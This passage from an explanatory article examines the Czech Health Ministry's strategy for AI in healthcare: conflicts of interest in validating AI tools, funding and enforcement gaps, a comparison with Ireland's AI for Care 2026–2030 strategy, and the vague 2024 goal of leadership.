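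The University of Ostrava does not report any deadlines or division of tasks, so the action plans will have to settle both. The tasks could be divided according to the partners' strengths. The Czech Medical Association can ask its specialist societies to write clinical recommendations, and the postgraduate institute can train doctors. The AI association has contacts with developers, who know what their programs can do and which documents they can provide.

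Makers have a financial interest in the results of validation, which is one of the memorandum's tasks. The Czech Medical Association's society for AI invited journalists to a press conference on 5 May 2026 to introduce the patient handbook. The invitation lists the AI association's speaker as Matěj Misař, who heads Carebot, a company that sells AI for reading X-rays and mammograms. His subject was how makers ensure quality and patient safety. Makers should explain this, but they shouldn't help decide whether their own or their competitors' products pass a test.

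Even a technical choice, such as how to test a program, can favour one company. Suppose two mammography programs find the same number of cancers, but one is better at finding small tumours and the other raises fewer false alarms. The first will score higher if the test gives more weight to early detection, and the second if it gives more weight to saving time. A company that helps write the test will know which version suits its product.

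Some of the doctors and officials also have several roles. Volný advises the minister, was the lead author of the strategy's chapter on science and research, and chairs the Czech Medical Association's society for AI, which contributed significantly to the memorandum. Gřunděl is the society's secretary. In his lecture slides, *AI a moderní technologie (nejen) v neurologii* (2025), Volný disclosed that he was a consultant to Carebot and a "key opinion leader" for Brainomix, a maker of stroke-imaging software. The AI association gave Vojtěch its 2026 award for healthcare. The ministry announced the award in a post shared by Zdrávko ČR on 11 November, less than two weeks before he presented the strategy.

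None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, and Volný disclosed his ties himself. He describes the memorandum as the result of a long effort to bring together universities, professional societies, patient organisations, the postgraduate institute and the state, although no patient organisation is among the four signatories. Such cooperation has advantages. A country of fewer than 11 million people has few experts in medical AI, and many of the best have worked with a company because companies build the tools.

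Without excluding the industry, the ministry could publish the interests of everyone who works on validation, finalise each test before makers submit their products, and leave the final judgement to people without ties to the companies concerned. These rules would cost almost nothing and also protect Volný and Gřunděl from suspicion if a Carebot product did well.

### Money and pressure

Neither Domácí Politika nor Brejlová mentions a budget or numerical indicators for the strategy, though the action plans could include both. In the spring, the ministry had no grants reserved for AI in healthcare. General research grants suit a university team with a three-year project, but not a competence centre that needs permanent staff. The memorandum mentions cooperation under EU4Health, the European Union's health funding programme, but the current programme ends in 2027, just as the first action plans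 are starting.

Some of the most useful work is cheap. Suppose the ministry wants a common test for chest X-ray programs, using 5,000 images. If two radiologists each spend two minutes on every image, at CZK 1,200 an hour, the readings take about 333 hours and cost CZK 400,000. The ministry could then test every competing program on the same images, as long as the makers never saw them in advance. Collecting and anonymising the images would cost extra, but the total would still be small next to what hospitals spend on the programs. Lack of money is therefore a poor reason to skip the writing and testing, even though it is a good reason not to buy AI for every hospital.

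Nothing in the press reports suggests a penalty for missing a deadline. The ministry will evaluate its own tasks, and its record on AI is mixed. The strategy appeared about a year late, and the guideline for IT departments was still unfinished in the spring. On Root.cz, Kajzar writes that he has seen dozens of excellent plans lose their substance on their way through politics. A yearly evaluation would be a better safeguard if the ministry published it in full, including which tasks it hadn't finished and why.

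The ministry's guidelines are advisory, so it can't rely on them to make hospitals act. It could issue a decree making a common test a condition of payment, or require the test in the university hospitals it founded. The second option is quicker and would show whether the test works before every small hospital had to use it.

### Ireland's strategy

Ireland launched a comparable strategy, AI for Care 2026–2030, on 11 March 2026. According to OECD's *AI for Care* (2026), the Department of Health developed the strategy with the Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public health services, and a working group of more than 30 stakeholders.

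| | Czechia | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Main owner | Health Ministry | Department of Health and HSE |
| Who introduces the tools | Providers, each for itself | Largely the HSE |
| Detailed plan | Yearly action plans, the first due in spring 2027 | A five-year plan in an implementation framework |
| Money for AI | No budget reported | Funding not yet approved at the launch |
| Numerical aims | None reported | Documentation time cut by "up to 40%" |

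Ireland's clearest advantage is that one organisation, the HSE, can introduce a tool across the country. Its *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare* lists a national AI-supported system for stroke decisions and more than 30 other projects among the work already under way. The Czech ministry could recommend such a stroke system, but each hospital would have to choose, buy and connect its own.

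Ireland also has a body like the one Czechia is still planning. Its AI and Automation Centre of Excellence has existed since 2024 (Lynch, 2025, *Expanded role of HSE AI and Automation centre*) and sets the rules for using AI tools (HSE, *AI and Automation Centre of Excellence (CoE)*). But a single owner doesn't remove every dispute about who decides. Tom Laffan, the HSE's chief data and analytics officer, told a committee that governance was among the most significant issues to resolve (Lynch, 2025, *Governance identified as ‘challenge’ in HSE AI strategy*).

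The Irish plan sensibly begins with uses of AI that have already proved successful, such as diagnostics and administration. The health service is to introduce these in the first year, extend them in years two and three, and look at newer uses in years four and five, according to HTN's *National AI strategy launched in Ireland*. Each project starts as a small trial, then becomes a pilot, and spreads nationally only if it succeeds. The Czech ministry could copy this without Ireland's institutions, since 41.9% of its survey respondents were interested in pilot projects.

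Ireland was not much further ahead on funding at the launch. HTN reports that the implementation plan still needed approval from senior managers, along with the funding. A week later, the health minister, Jennifer Carroll MacNeill, told parliament in a written answer that the HSE would publish its implementation framework "shortly", but she named no sum (Dáil Éireann, *Parliamentary Debates*, 2026). *Ireland's first national strategy on AI in healthcare* (O'Shea, 2026) adds that the governance bodies set out in the framework are to monitor the plan and keep it up to date.

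Ireland does have a larger budget for the systems that AI depends on. The HSE planned to invest €263 million in digital health in 2026, up 38% from €190 million a year earlier, according to HTN's *Irish Health Service Executive’s digital for care capital plan outlines €263 million* (2026). The budget covers digital health generally rather than AI specifically, and includes €27 million for a wireless network and €8 million for a shared care record.

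The Irish figures for benefits are weaker than they sound. gov.ie's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy* says AI scribes will cut documentation time by "up to 40%". A 5% saving would also fit that wording, and the large American study by Rotenstein and colleagues found a saving of about 10%. HTN cites a hospital whose stroke software increased clot detection by 100%, but without the original number, the increase could be from two clots to four.

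At the launch, the head of the HSE said that AI had saved the health service more than a million hours, according to Echo Live's *AI has saved the health services over ‘a million hours’*. At 1,700 working hours a year, that is a year's work for nearly 600 full-time employees. The number could be right, but such totals usually multiply an estimated saving per task by the number of tasks, so a small error in the estimate becomes a large one in the total. The Czech ministry would do better to choose a few modest measures and check them against computer logs.

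### The 2024 plan to become a leader

An earlier action plan, presented at the AI association's conference in autumn 2024, aimed to make Czechia a leader in introducing AI in healthcare by 2026. CzechTrade reported that Petr Fiala, then prime minister, and Válek, then health minister, endorsed it.

When an applicant asked the Health Ministry in February 2026 for official strategies and frameworks on AI in healthcare, the ministry named the two national strategies and its guidelines, but not the 2024 plan. Officials may have carried some of the plan's ideas into the goals for 2025. Both politicians who had endorsed the plan were out of office by the time the ministry answered.

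It is hard to say whether Czechia reached the goal, because "leader" is so vague. Many Czech hospitals use or test AI, but the surveys differ too much to rank the country against others. The goal looks clearly out of reach on payment, since insurers covered only one AI-based service in 2026, according to POSITIV Business & Style. On common rules, Czechia was behind Ireland, which had a national strategy more than eight months earlier.

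The 2024 goal would have failed Foldyna Hellová's test. It had a date, but CzechTrade's account names nobody responsible for reaching it and no measure of success. If the goal had been "by the end of 2026, every stroke centre will use a validated program to read brain scans", anyone could check whether it was met. If the 2027 action plans only promise to "support the spread of validated tools", the officials who write the final review in 2030 won't be able to tell whether the plans succeeded.
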